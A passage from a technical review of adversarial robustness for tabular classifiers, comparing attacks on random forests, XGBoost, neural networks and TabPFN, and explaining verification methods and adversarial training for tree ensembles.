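The choice of attack can change which model looks more robust. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) tested random forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets with ZOO, HopSkipJump and Square Attack, and small neural networks on two of those datasets with FGSM and PGD. One dataset covers phishing web addresses (48 features), and the other three cover network traffic: UNSW-NB15 (43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (10) and HIKARI-2021 (83).

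The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Because the unit is a standard deviation, these budgets are not comparable with budgets on features scaled from 0 to 1. Rajhans and Khawarey measured accuracy at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 and averaged the results into what they call the robustness index:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε.

An index of 1 means the model was correct on every input at every budget. If the attack were perfect, the index would equal the average minimal distortion divided by ε_max, with each distortion capped at ε_max. For example, if ε_max is 0.3, five inputs with minimal distortions of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 would give an index of 0.38. A weaker attack gives a higher index for the same model.

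| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI under ZOO | RI under HopSkipJump | RI under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
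| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely affected XGBoost, lowering the index to 0.980 from an accuracy of 0.981. Square Attack lowered it to 0.362 on the same model. Under ZOO, XGBoost looks more robust than the forest on all four datasets. Under Square Attack, it is less robust on three of them, narrowly so on two. (The forest's ZOO figure for UNSW-NB15 is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.949 instead of 0.806. With the higher figure, the forest would look more robust than XGBoost on that dataset.)

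Rajhans and Khawarey tested whether ZOO simply had too few queries. They first let it measure the slope for 12%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the features. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970, while the forest's fell from 0.957 to 0.926. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 left XGBoost's index at 0.920 and lowered the forest's from 0.843 to 0.820. On UNSW-NB15, measuring more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

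They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the flat output of boosted trees, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that more queries of the same kind do not help. The experiment did not vary the width h, and the paper does not state its value. A larger width would cross more thresholds and might give ZOO a usable gradient estimate.

The width may also explain why ZOO did better against forests. Rajhans and Khawarey say averaging makes a forest's boundary smoother, but an average of step functions is still a step function, with zero slope inside every box. Their forests had deeper trees than their XGBoost models, up to 12 levels against 6 on the phishing data. Deeper trees can have many more thresholds, so a change of fixed width is more likely to cross one. The study did not test this explanation either.

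On the phishing data, ZOO did worse than Square Attack despite making more queries per input at each budget (980 versus 150), so unequal query counts do not explain the gap. HopSkipJump is harder to judge because Rajhans and Khawarey ran it for only eight rounds on 120 test inputs, compared with 300 inputs for the other two attacks. More rounds might have brought it closer to Square Attack.

The figures in the table come from single runs, but Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the main comparison with five random seeds, which changed the training data, the models and the test inputs. XGBoost's average gap between ZOO and Square Attack was 0.575 (standard deviation 0.029) on the phishing data and between 0.534 and 0.541 on the other datasets. The gap is much larger than the variation between runs.

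The comparison between trees and networks is much weaker because they faced different attacks. On the phishing data, the network's index was 0.610 under FGSM, while XGBoost's was 0.362 under Square Attack. The network was also less accurate to begin with, at 0.857. Rajhans and Khawarey ran no black-box attacks on the networks because they considered gradient attacks strictly stronger there, which is not always true in practice. They also didn't run a leaf-based or exact attack on the trees, so even 0.362 may overstate XGBoost's robustness. They retrained the trees on Square Attack examples, with mixed results.

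An attack that fails to change a model's prediction can still change the explanation for it. ZOO's changes to the inputs altered the XGBoost models' SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A security analyst who relied on these values could get a misleading explanation of a correct alert. It is unclear whether boosted trees are more susceptible to this than forests. Their explanations were less stable than the forests' on all four datasets under ZOO, but more stable on HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack.

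### Gradient masking in networks

ZOO's failure on XGBoost resembles gradient masking in networks, where gradients can be close to zero or point in unhelpful directions. Unlike masking, a tree ensemble's flatness is obvious from its design. PGD can't run on a standard forest, so people are unlikely to mistake its failure for robustness. On a masked network, PGD runs normally and produces a plausible score, as ZOO did on XGBoost.

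A common warning sign is an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one, since PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey saw this pattern in both their networks. On the phishing data, the index was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. PGD was weaker because it took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. In a separate experiment on UNSW-NB15, increasing the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the index under PGD from 0.761 to 0.674, below FGSM's 0.713. Steps that are too short explain the result more simply than the cause Rajhans and Khawarey propose, which is the way PGD pulls features back to the edge of the budget.

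Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a gradient attack. *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, reports this for TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. On a breast cancer dataset with 142 test inputs, PGD with a budget of 0.25 fooled TabPFN on only 12. Scholten then attacked a logistic regression model, an easier target because it is linear, and gave the resulting examples to TabPFN. The attack fooled the linear model on 39 inputs, and about 37 of those examples (94.9%) also fooled TabPFN. With a budget of 1, the direct attack succeeded on 56 inputs and the transferred attack on about 129.

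TabPFN's gradients evidently led PGD away from harmful changes that an attack on a much simpler model could find. The effect was similar on a spam dataset but weaker on other datasets. On the Ionosphere data, only 45.5% of the adversarial examples generated against logistic regression fooled TabPFN at the smallest budget. These extra tests used FGSM, which is a weaker attack than PGD, and the thesis did not include tree ensembles.

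### Attacking one family through another

Adversarial examples made against a surrogate can also transfer between networks and trees. Two models fitted to the same data often rely on similar patterns, so a change that pushes an input towards the wrong class for one may do the same for the other. The attacker can train a network, use its gradients to make an adversarial example, and try that example on a tree ensemble. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) was the first broad study of transfer between different kinds of model, and it included decision trees as well as networks.

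In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, along with five conventional networks, a random forest and XGBoost, then tested each model's adversarial examples on all the others. Their attack follows gradients first, then runs a genetic search that combines and mutates candidate changes. For the tree models, they used only the genetic search. The three datasets cover loan applications, web addresses and patients in intensive care.

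The table shows results for XGBoost and TabPFNv2 with a budget of 0.5. Each figure is the percentage of positive cases, such as phishing addresses, that the model still classified correctly. The ± values are standard deviations over five runs of the attack.

| Dataset | Target | No attack | Examples made on the other model | Examples made on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | XGBoost | 67.9 | 32.7 ± 0.9 | 10.3 ± 0.7 |
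| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 59.6 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 0.4 |
| Web addresses | XGBoost | 97.4 | 53.1 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 0.9 |
| Web addresses | TabPFNv2 | 97.0 | 62.5 ± 0.9 | 25.4 ± 1.2 |
| Intensive care | XGBoost | 80.4 | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 35.7 ± 0.7 |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 70.5 | 50.4 ± 1.1 | 30.8 ± 1.0 |

Attacks transferred about equally well in both directions. Examples made on one model caused between 48% and 61% of the drop that a direct attack on the other caused. An attacker without access to an XGBoost model could therefore do substantial damage with examples made on a foundation model, which requires no training of its own.

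Forests gave less consistent results. On the web addresses, examples made on TabPFNv2 lowered the forest's score only from 95.9% to 82.2%, while a direct attack lowered it to 48.3%. On the loan data, however, examples made on a network called VIME lowered the forest's score from 64.6% to 6.5%, while the direct attack lowered it only to 27.5%. The direct attack had clearly missed many harmful changes, so its figure greatly overstated the forest's robustness. VIME's examples also lowered XGBoost's score to 10.2%, about the same as the direct attack's 10.3%.

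Attacks transferred less evenly between the conventional networks and trees. On the loan data, examples made on VIME lowered XGBoost's score from 67.9% to 10.2%, but examples made on XGBoost lowered VIME's only from 67.1% to 50.7%. One possible reason is that an attack on a tree can stop just past a threshold, where the tiny extra distance changes the tree's output but hardly changes a network's. The genetic search also favours small changes, which leaves little margin for differences between models. Djilani and colleagues did not test these explanations.

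The small standard deviations in the table can make the results look more precise than they are, because they reflect randomness in the attack, not differences between retrained models. The choice of surrogate affects the score much more. On the loan data, the forest scored 6.5% under VIME's examples and 55.4% under those from another network, STG. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because an attack using a different surrogate might succeed.

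An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the training data. To copy a foundation model exactly, the attacker must give the copy the same labelled rows as input. Djilani and colleagues attacked copies of TabPFNv2 that had different rows, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the original. On the loan data, the original scored 9.2% when the copy had exactly the same rows, 32.6% when it had other rows from the same dataset, and 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the original rows. The standard deviations in the last two cases were 10.1 and 6.0 percentage points, so the outcome depended heavily on which rows the attacker had. They did not repeat this test with trees as the target.

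An attack can fail to transfer even between two trees trained on the same data. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that many equally accurate trees rely on different features, so an attack on one may fail on another. They suggest that a defender who detects an attack could switch to a different tree. An attacker who can query the target could respond with the hybrid attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe, which start with an example from a surrogate and adjust it using the target's outputs.

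## How is robustness proved for each kind of model?

A verifier has to account for every allowed change to an input, because a failed attack does not prove that the input is robust. There are infinitely many such changes, but a verifier can check the boxes where a tree ensemble's output is constant, or the regions where a ReLU network is linear, instead of single inputs. There may still be far too many boxes or regions to check one by one.

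### Why exact proofs are hard

A single tree is easy to verify. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, find the box of inputs that reach each leaf and measure the distance from the given input to every box with a wrong answer. The shortest of these distances is the minimal distortion, the smallest change to the input that makes the tree wrong. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

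Ensembles are much harder because an attacker needs a combination of leaves, one per tree, that a single input can reach. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding such a combination is hard by using 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "x₀ is true, or x₁ is false, or x₂ is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all.

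They turn each clause into a small tree, in which a feature above 0.5 stands for a true variable. The tree for the clause above tests x₀, x₁ and x₂ in turn. The clause is false only on the path where x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false. If there are 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of this path has a value of −13 and every other leaf has +1. An input that satisfies all the clauses scores +13, and an input that violates any clause scores at most −13 + 12 = −1.

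The ensemble can therefore produce a positive score only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A method that could always determine quickly whether an ensemble's answer can flip would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no one knows how to do. The difficulty remains even when the trees are shallow, since the trees used here have only three splits each.

Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks too, as Chen and colleagues note. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If the allowed changes to the network's input can put 20 units in either state, there are up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and with 100 such units there are up to about 10³⁰. The network is linear within each combination, so checking one is easy, but checking them all may not be possible.

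These results describe the worst case, so a particular forest, such as one trained on medical records, may not be hard to verify. How hard it is depends on the model, the input and the method.

### Turning a tree into an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues write the ensemble as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. They then use a general-purpose solver to find the minimal distortion. They illustrate the method on a tree with four leaves and two features.

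The root tests whether a < 2. If so, the next test is whether a < 1; otherwise, it is whether b < 1. The program has a predicate variable for each test (p₀, p₁ and p₂, in that order), which equals 1 if the test is true. It also has a leaf variable for each leaf (l₁ to l₄), which equals 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf.

Suppose the original input has a = 0 and b = 3. It reaches the first leaf and gets a score of −2, so the attacker needs a score of at least 0. The table shows the smallest change that reaches each leaf, measured by its squared L2 norm.

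| Leaf | Where it applies | Value | p₀, p₁, p₂ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l₁ | a below 1 | −2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| l₂ | a from 1 to below 2 | +1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| l₃ | a at least 2, b below 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | 8 |
| l₄ | a at least 2, b at least 1 | +2 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

With so few leaves, the answer is obvious. The attacker should raise a from 0 to 1, which leads to the second leaf. The integer program expresses the same reasoning in a form that also works for large ensembles:

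minimise 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂

subject to

- p₁ ≤ p₀
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1
- l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄)
- l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂
- l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.

The first line keeps the tests consistent, since any value of a below 1 is also below 2. The second allows only one leaf. The next three connect the leaves to the tests, so that l₂, for example, can equal 1 only if p₀ is 1 and p₁ is 0. The last, the mislabel constraint, requires the score to reach the wrong side of zero. The objective gives the sizes of change listed in the table. For the L0 norm, it becomes 1 − p₁ + p₂, which counts the changed features. For L∞, the program adds one variable that must be at least as large as the change to every feature, and minimises it.

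In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, but all the trees share the predicate variables, so the value of a feature must be consistent across every tree that tests it. The mislabel constraint sums the values of the chosen leaves across all the trees.

The solver fixes some predicates at 0 or 1, computes a lower bound on the cost of the remaining problem, and drops any branch that cannot improve on the best solution found so far. It can compute this bound by letting the predicates take fractional values. In the example, it could put one-third of the input in the first leaf and two-thirds in the second. The score would be −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, which meets the mislabel constraint at a cost of 2/3. A real input cannot be split between leaves, but the result proves that the true cost, which is 1, is at least 2/3.

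Chen and colleagues tested this relaxation on its own for nine ordinary boosted models. Without the requirement for whole numbers, the bounds averaged only 12% to 31% of the exact minimal distortion, and the calculation still took at least roughly half as long as the exact method.

### Exact answers for stumps, loose bounds for trees

Ensembles of stumps are much easier to verify under the L∞ norm, because the worst case for the ensemble is the sum of the worst cases for the separate features. Andriushchenko and Hein find each feature's worst case by sorting its thresholds and checking the score in every interval between them that the attacker can reach. With T stumps, this takes O(T log T) time per input, mostly for sorting.

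For example, take an input with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, a budget of 0.1 and a positive true class. The ensemble has three stumps:

- +1 if x₁ ≥ 0.45, otherwise −1
- +1 if x₁ < 0.55, otherwise −1
- +0.5 if x₂ ≥ 0.2, otherwise −0.5.

The score starts at 2.5. The attacker can move x₁ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, which covers three intervals.

| Value of x₁ | First stump | Second stump | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
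| 0.40 to below 0.45 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.45 to below 0.55 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The lowest sum for x₁ is 0. The attacker cannot bring x₂ below 0.2, so the third stump always contributes +0.5. The exact minimum for the ensemble is +0.5, which proves that the input is robust.

This method relies on the L∞ norm. Under L1, the features share one budget and the problem becomes hard again. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, prove this with stumps that each test a different feature. For example, crossing three thresholds might use just under 3, 5 and 7 units of the budget and move the score towards the wrong class by 3, 5 and 7. If the budget is 10 and the score has to move by 10, the attacker can cross the first and third thresholds. If the budget and the required change are both 11, no combination works. Finding an attack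 therefore requires choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total, which is the NP-hard subset sum problem.

Deeper trees are hard even under L∞, because one tree can combine tests on several features. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore compute a bound instead. For each tree, they find the worst leaf that the attacker can reach, and then add up the results:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σ_t y·f_t(x + δ) ≥ Σ_t min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f_t(x + δ).

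The right-hand side allows a different change to the input for each tree, although a real attacker must use the same change for all of them. The bound can therefore be too pessimistic, but it never certifies an input that is not robust. The work for each tree is proportional to its number of leaves, so the bound is fast enough to use during robust training.

The three stumps show how loose the bound can be. The first stump's minimum is −1, which requires x₁ to be below 0.45. The second's is also −1 but requires x₁ to be at least 0.55, so the two minima can't occur together. The third stays at +0.5. The separate minima add up to −1.5, so the bound can't certify the input, even though the exact minimum is +0.5.

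### Tightening the bound by merging trees

Chen and colleagues tighten this bound by checking which leaves are compatible. They first discard every leaf outside the attacker's reach. They then draw a graph with a point for each remaining leaf, and join two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. An attack needs one leaf from every tree, and there must be at least one input that their boxes all contain.

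Checking the boxes in pairs is enough to tell whether they all share a point. On a single feature, each box is an interval, and if every pair of intervals overlaps, all of them share a point. The same is true of boxes with any number of features, because each feature can be checked separately. If two leaves are joined in a graph whenever their boxes overlap, a possible combination of leaves is a clique, a set in which every pair is joined. The exact worst case is the clique whose leaf values do the most harm.

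The exact method takes min{O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ)} time for K trees with up to n leaves each and d features. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, the second expression is on the order of 1,600², or about 2.6 million, with two features and about 10⁶⁴ with 20. The method is therefore practical only for very few features or very few trees.

For larger models, Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups, usually of two to four. They list the compatible combinations of leaves within each group, treat each combination as a single new leaf, and add up the groups' worst cases. In the example above, merging the first two stumps removes the impossible combination of −1 and −1. The worst remaining sum for the pair is 0, so the bound rises from −1.5 to +0.5, which is exact. If a bound is still too loose, they can merge the groups again, and the bound is valid after any round.

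The table compares this method with the integer program on ordinary boosted models. The distances are average L∞ distortions on features scaled to the range 0 to 1, and the times are per input.

| Dataset | Exact minimum | Time | Lower bound from merging | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| covtype | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.022 | 3.4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.014 | 1,150 s | 0.012 | 11.8 s |
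| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |
| MNIST | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.1 s |
| webspam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |

On HIGGS, merging was roughly 3,000 times faster than the exact method and gave a bound about 79% as large as the exact value. The bound was loosest on webspam, at about two-thirds of the exact value. The exact method was too slow to run on all 500 test inputs for covtype, HIGGS and the two image datasets, so its averages there cover only 50 inputs, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

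On a 200-tree MNIST model trained for robustness, the method certified 78% of test inputs at a budget of 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per input, compared with about ten minutes for the integer program.

### Bounds for networks

A network verifier can make the same kind of error as the per-tree bound. Consider the function

0.1 + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁),

with x₁ anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The two ReLU terms cancel, so the value is always 0.1. Interval bounds, the simplest method for networks, give a range for each unit and then combine the ranges as if the units were independent. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2, so the result is a range from 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The lower end is negative, so the method cannot certify the input. It has given x₁ two different values at once, just as the per-tree bound did with the stumps.

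A linear relaxation bounds each unit's output in terms of its input. For an input z between −0.2 and 0.2, it allows any ReLU output between max(0, z) and the straight line (z + 0.2)/2. Both units now have to use the same z. The gap between the curve and the line is largest at z = 0, where it is 0.1, so the two units can differ by at most 0.1. This narrows the range for the whole function to between 0 and 0.2, but a lower bound of zero still doesn't prove that the function stays positive.

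Splitting the problem into two cases resolves this. Both units output x₁ if x₁ is at least 0, and both output 0 if x₁ is negative, so the result is exactly 0.1 in either case. A complete verifier can keep splitting units until it proves robustness or finds an adversarial example, but the number of cases can double with each split. A relaxed verifier stops earlier and may leave some inputs undecided.

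The clique method does not apply directly to networks. Each threshold in a tree applies to a single feature, so the tree's regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Later layers of a network combine features, which produces regions with slanted sides. Three slanted strips can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point, so checking pairs is no longer enough. Chen and colleagues also note that existing network verifiers cannot be applied directly to trees, because a tree's output is a step function.

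A regular public competition compares network verifiers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. All tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final test problems. These rules make the competition a fairer test than comparing times from separate papers, but it covers only networks.

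### How long exact verification takes

Gerlach and colleagues timed exact verification of tree ensembles on the six datasets from their study of forests and boosted trees. They used Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program with SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core. The solver only had to decide whether an attack existed within a fixed budget, which can be much easier than finding the minimal distortion.

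Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. Within each dataset, the slowest kind of model took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Ordinary boosted trees were among the fastest. Ordinary forests and forests trained with two common robust methods, GROOT and Robust RF, took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees. Forests trained with Treant, another robust method, were quicker to verify than most other forests.

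The GROOT and Robust RF forests trained quickly but took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Robust Boost, a version of Andriushchenko and Hein's method, was slow to train, and verifying it took about a tenth of the training time. Verification time matters when developers tune a model for robustness, because they have to verify every candidate.

Gerlach and colleagues conclude that boosted trees are far easier to verify than forests. However, they tuned each method separately, so the models differed in depth and number of trees. In another experiment, with ordinary forests, verification time grew with both depth and number of trees, either exponentially or as a high power. They doubt that size explains the whole difference, but they did not compare models of equal size.

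Robust training can also leave a model too complex for an exact solver. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model of 1,000 trees, up to six levels deep, on adversarial examples of handwritten digits. After a day on a six-core machine, the solver was still searching for the smallest change that would make the model misclassify a digit.

Gerlach and colleagues say that exact verification is generally possible for tree ensembles but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. Their claim about networks relies on a 2020 survey that predates several rounds of the verification competition. They timed verification only for trees, so their results do not show how much faster a tree ensemble is to verify than a network of similar accuracy.

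### Training ensembles that are easy to verify

Another option is to restrict training to models that are easy to verify. Networks can use orthogonal layers, which preserve distances, so a small change to the input cannot grow as it passes through them. This gives the network a known Lipschitz constant. The 2025 paper on block reflector orthogonal layers takes this approach. Tree ensembles have no finite Lipschitz constant, so they need a different restriction.

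*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the thresholds of different trees far apart. An ensemble is "large-spread" for a budget ε if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within the same tree may be closer together. An attacker can move a feature by at most ε in either direction, and so can never use the same feature against two trees at once.

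The earlier stumps break this rule because their thresholds on x₁, 0.45 and 0.55, are only 0.1 apart, and a budget of 0.1 requires a gap of more than 0.2. If the second threshold were 0.7, the attacker could cross only the first. The separate minima would then be −1, +1 and +0.5, which add up to the exact worst case of +0.5. In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees use different features, so they never conflict.

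Calzavara and colleagues first applied this to forests that decide by majority vote. For each tree, their verifier finds the smallest change that produces a wrong vote. Every vote counts equally, so the attacker should always start with the smallest changes. The verifier therefore sorts the changes by size and checks whether enough of them fit within the attacker's limit to produce a wrong majority. This takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with N nodes in total, and it works for every Lp norm.

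Boosted trees don't have equal votes, since their leaves can hold any score. This isn't a problem under L∞, because attacking one tree leaves the budget for the others unchanged. The verifier adds up the scores of the worst reachable leaf in every tree, which is the same calculation as the per-tree bound. In a large-spread ensemble, the result is exact, and the time grows linearly with the number of nodes. Under L0, L1 and L2, the attacker has to weigh how much of the budget each change uses against the damage it does, and Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard. Their algorithm for these norms is fast when the budget is a small whole number, such as three changed features, but can be slow when the budget needs many decimal places.

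The two studies also enforce the spread differently. For forests, the training algorithm grows more trees than it needs, picks those that conflict least, and shifts their thresholds until they are far enough apart. For boosted trees, a modified version of LightGBM records the thresholds already in use and excludes any that are too close to them from later trees.

The table shows how much this reduced accuracy at the largest L∞ budget for each dataset. The forests have 101 trees with up to six levels of splits. REWEMA is a malware dataset, and the two image datasets each use only two classes. The ± values show the uncertainty due to test inputs that the verifier could not decide in time.

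| Dataset | Model | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Forest | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 51% ± 1 | 89% |
| MNIST | Forest | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 67% ± 5 | 94% |
| REWEMA | Forest | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| webspam | Forest | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Boosted | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 68% ± 21 | 88% |
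| MNIST | Boosted | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 85% ± 10 | 97% |
| webspam | Boosted | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 79% ± 18 | 96% |

The forests lost 0 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. On webspam, the forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained only one of robust accuracy. The boosted models lost no accuracy under L∞ and at most three points under L0 and L1. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that boosting does better because each new tree can make up for the weaknesses of earlier ones.

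The boosted models' gain in robustness is harder to determine. The ordinary Fashion-MNIST model's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 89%, and the large-spread model's was 88%. The restriction may have made the model much more robust or only made its robustness easier to measure.

The gain in verification speed is clearer. For the MNIST forests in the table, the large-spread verifier, CARVE, checked the whole test set in 129 seconds. SILVA, an exact verifier for ordinary ensembles, took 22,220 seconds with a limit of two minutes per input and left 168 inputs undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 undecided. Memory was also a problem for SILVA, even with 100 GB available.

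The boosted models allow a closer comparison, because Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary ensembles with the same number of trees and nodes as the large-spread ones. At the largest budget, SILVA took 2,142 seconds to verify 500 webspam inputs, and the large-spread verifier took 4 seconds. On MNIST, both took 3 seconds at the largest budget, while at the smallest SILVA took 1 second and the large-spread verifier took 13. Some ordinary ensembles can therefore be verified quickly, even though the problem is NP-hard in general.

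Accuracy could drop more with larger budgets or fewer features. On a feature scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.015 requires thresholds more than 0.03 apart, so at most 34 trees can use that feature. With a budget of 0.1, the limit is five. An ensemble with ten features could then have at most 50 trees, even if each tree used only one feature. The datasets in these studies have between 254 and 784 features, so the results may not apply to the data that banks and hospitals often use, which has far fewer.

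## Why does adversarial training for neural networks work poorly on trees?

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a network and adjusts all its weights in response. Boosting can't adjust a whole model this way because it adds new trees without changing the old ones. Adversarial training adapted to boosted trees can still improve robustness a great deal when training and testing use the same norm, but it usually helps less than methods designed for trees do. The best-known explanation is that fragile early trees stay in the model, but experiments so far suggest other causes as well.

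### The procedure for networks

One update of a network works like this:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Attack the network with its current weights, usually with several steps of PGD, to find a harmful change to each example within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the changed examples and its slope with respect to every weight.
4. Move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
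5. Discard the changed examples and start again with a new batch.

The third step holds each changed example fixed, although a different change might do more harm once the weights have moved. This works because the weights move very little. If the attack has found the worst change, the slope of the loss at that point is generally also the slope of the worst-case loss.

Adversarial training needs a fast attack, because the attack runs at every update. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. The training also needs parameters it can revise to remove the weakness the attack exploited. Finally, it needs small updates, so that the last attack is still a good indication of where the next version of the model is weak.

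### Cheap attacks on trees

PGD does not work on trees, but other attacks are fast enough to run during training, so attack speed is not the main obstacle. For adversarial boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues used a search that changes one feature at a time and visits each node of the ensemble at most once per change. Andriushchenko and Hein used ten rounds of their Cube attack on each input.

The quality of these attacks matters more, because an attack finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Andriushchenko and Hein argue that minimising a lower bound makes little sense for trees, because a tight upper bound can be computed efficiently. On MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6, the ensemble they trained with this upper bound had an exact robust accuracy of 96.2%, and the bound alone certified 95.9%.

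Upper bounds for networks are usually much looser than those for trees, and training a network to satisfy a loose bound can restrict it too much. Andriushchenko and Hein note that adversarially trained networks are usually more accurate and more robust to attacks than networks trained for certificates. In their experiments with trees, the order was reversed. Adversarial training therefore looks poor on trees partly because trees have a better alternative.

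### Regrowing a tree or adding another

The training algorithm can completely regrow a single tree after every attack because there are no earlier trees to preserve. But the new tree may be nothing like the one the attacker targeted.

In the earlier training set of 100 points, feature A separates the classes perfectly but narrowly, while feature B has wide gaps but gets two points wrong. Suppose the set also has a feature C that behaves just like A. An ordinary stump might split on A. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker can move every point across that threshold, and adversarial training adds the 100 changed copies to the set with their correct labels. No threshold on A now classifies more than 75% of the 200 points correctly. The attacker had no reason to change C, so a threshold on C still classifies all of them correctly, and the new stump splits there.

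The next attack changes C but not A. If the algorithm discards the first set of copies, as the network procedure does, A separates the classes perfectly again and the stump splits on it again. This cycle can repeat forever, with a robust accuracy of zero each time. If the algorithm keeps both sets of copies, a split on A or C is at most about 83% accurate, while a split on B is 98% accurate. The stump then splits on B, which the attacker can't exploit.

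In boosting, each new tree changes the score only slightly if its leaf values are small, so the adversarial examples from the last attack usually remain useful for training. But the algorithm cannot change the thresholds in earlier trees.

| Model | Can training revise the weakness? | Is the model similar after each update? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Yes, by changing the weights | Yes |
| Single tree, regrown each time | Yes, by choosing new splits | Not necessarily |
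| Random forest, regrown each time | Yes, by choosing new splits | Not necessarily |
| Boosted trees | Only by adding more trees | Yes, if leaf values are small |

### Outvoting an old threshold

A simplified example shows how leaving old trees in place can hurt robustness. Suppose that most negative points lie below 0.30 on some feature, a few unusual ones lie at 0.48, and the positive points lie at 0.52. Ten rounds of boosting have each added a stump with a threshold at 0.50, which contributes +0.1 at or above the threshold and −0.1 below it, so a positive point has a score of +1. An attacker with a budget of 0.07 can move that point to 0.45, where its score is −1.

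The training algorithm now adds the attacked copy to the training set. Under the exponential loss, the copy has a weight of about 2.7 and the original about 0.37, so the next stump mainly has to correct the copy. A threshold at 0.40 would do this, and most of the negative points would remain below it even after an attack. If each new stump again contributes ±0.1, ten of them only bring the copy's score to zero, so it takes eleven to classify the copy correctly.

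| Value of the feature | Score after the first ten rounds | Score after eleven more |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| 0.40 to below 0.50 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
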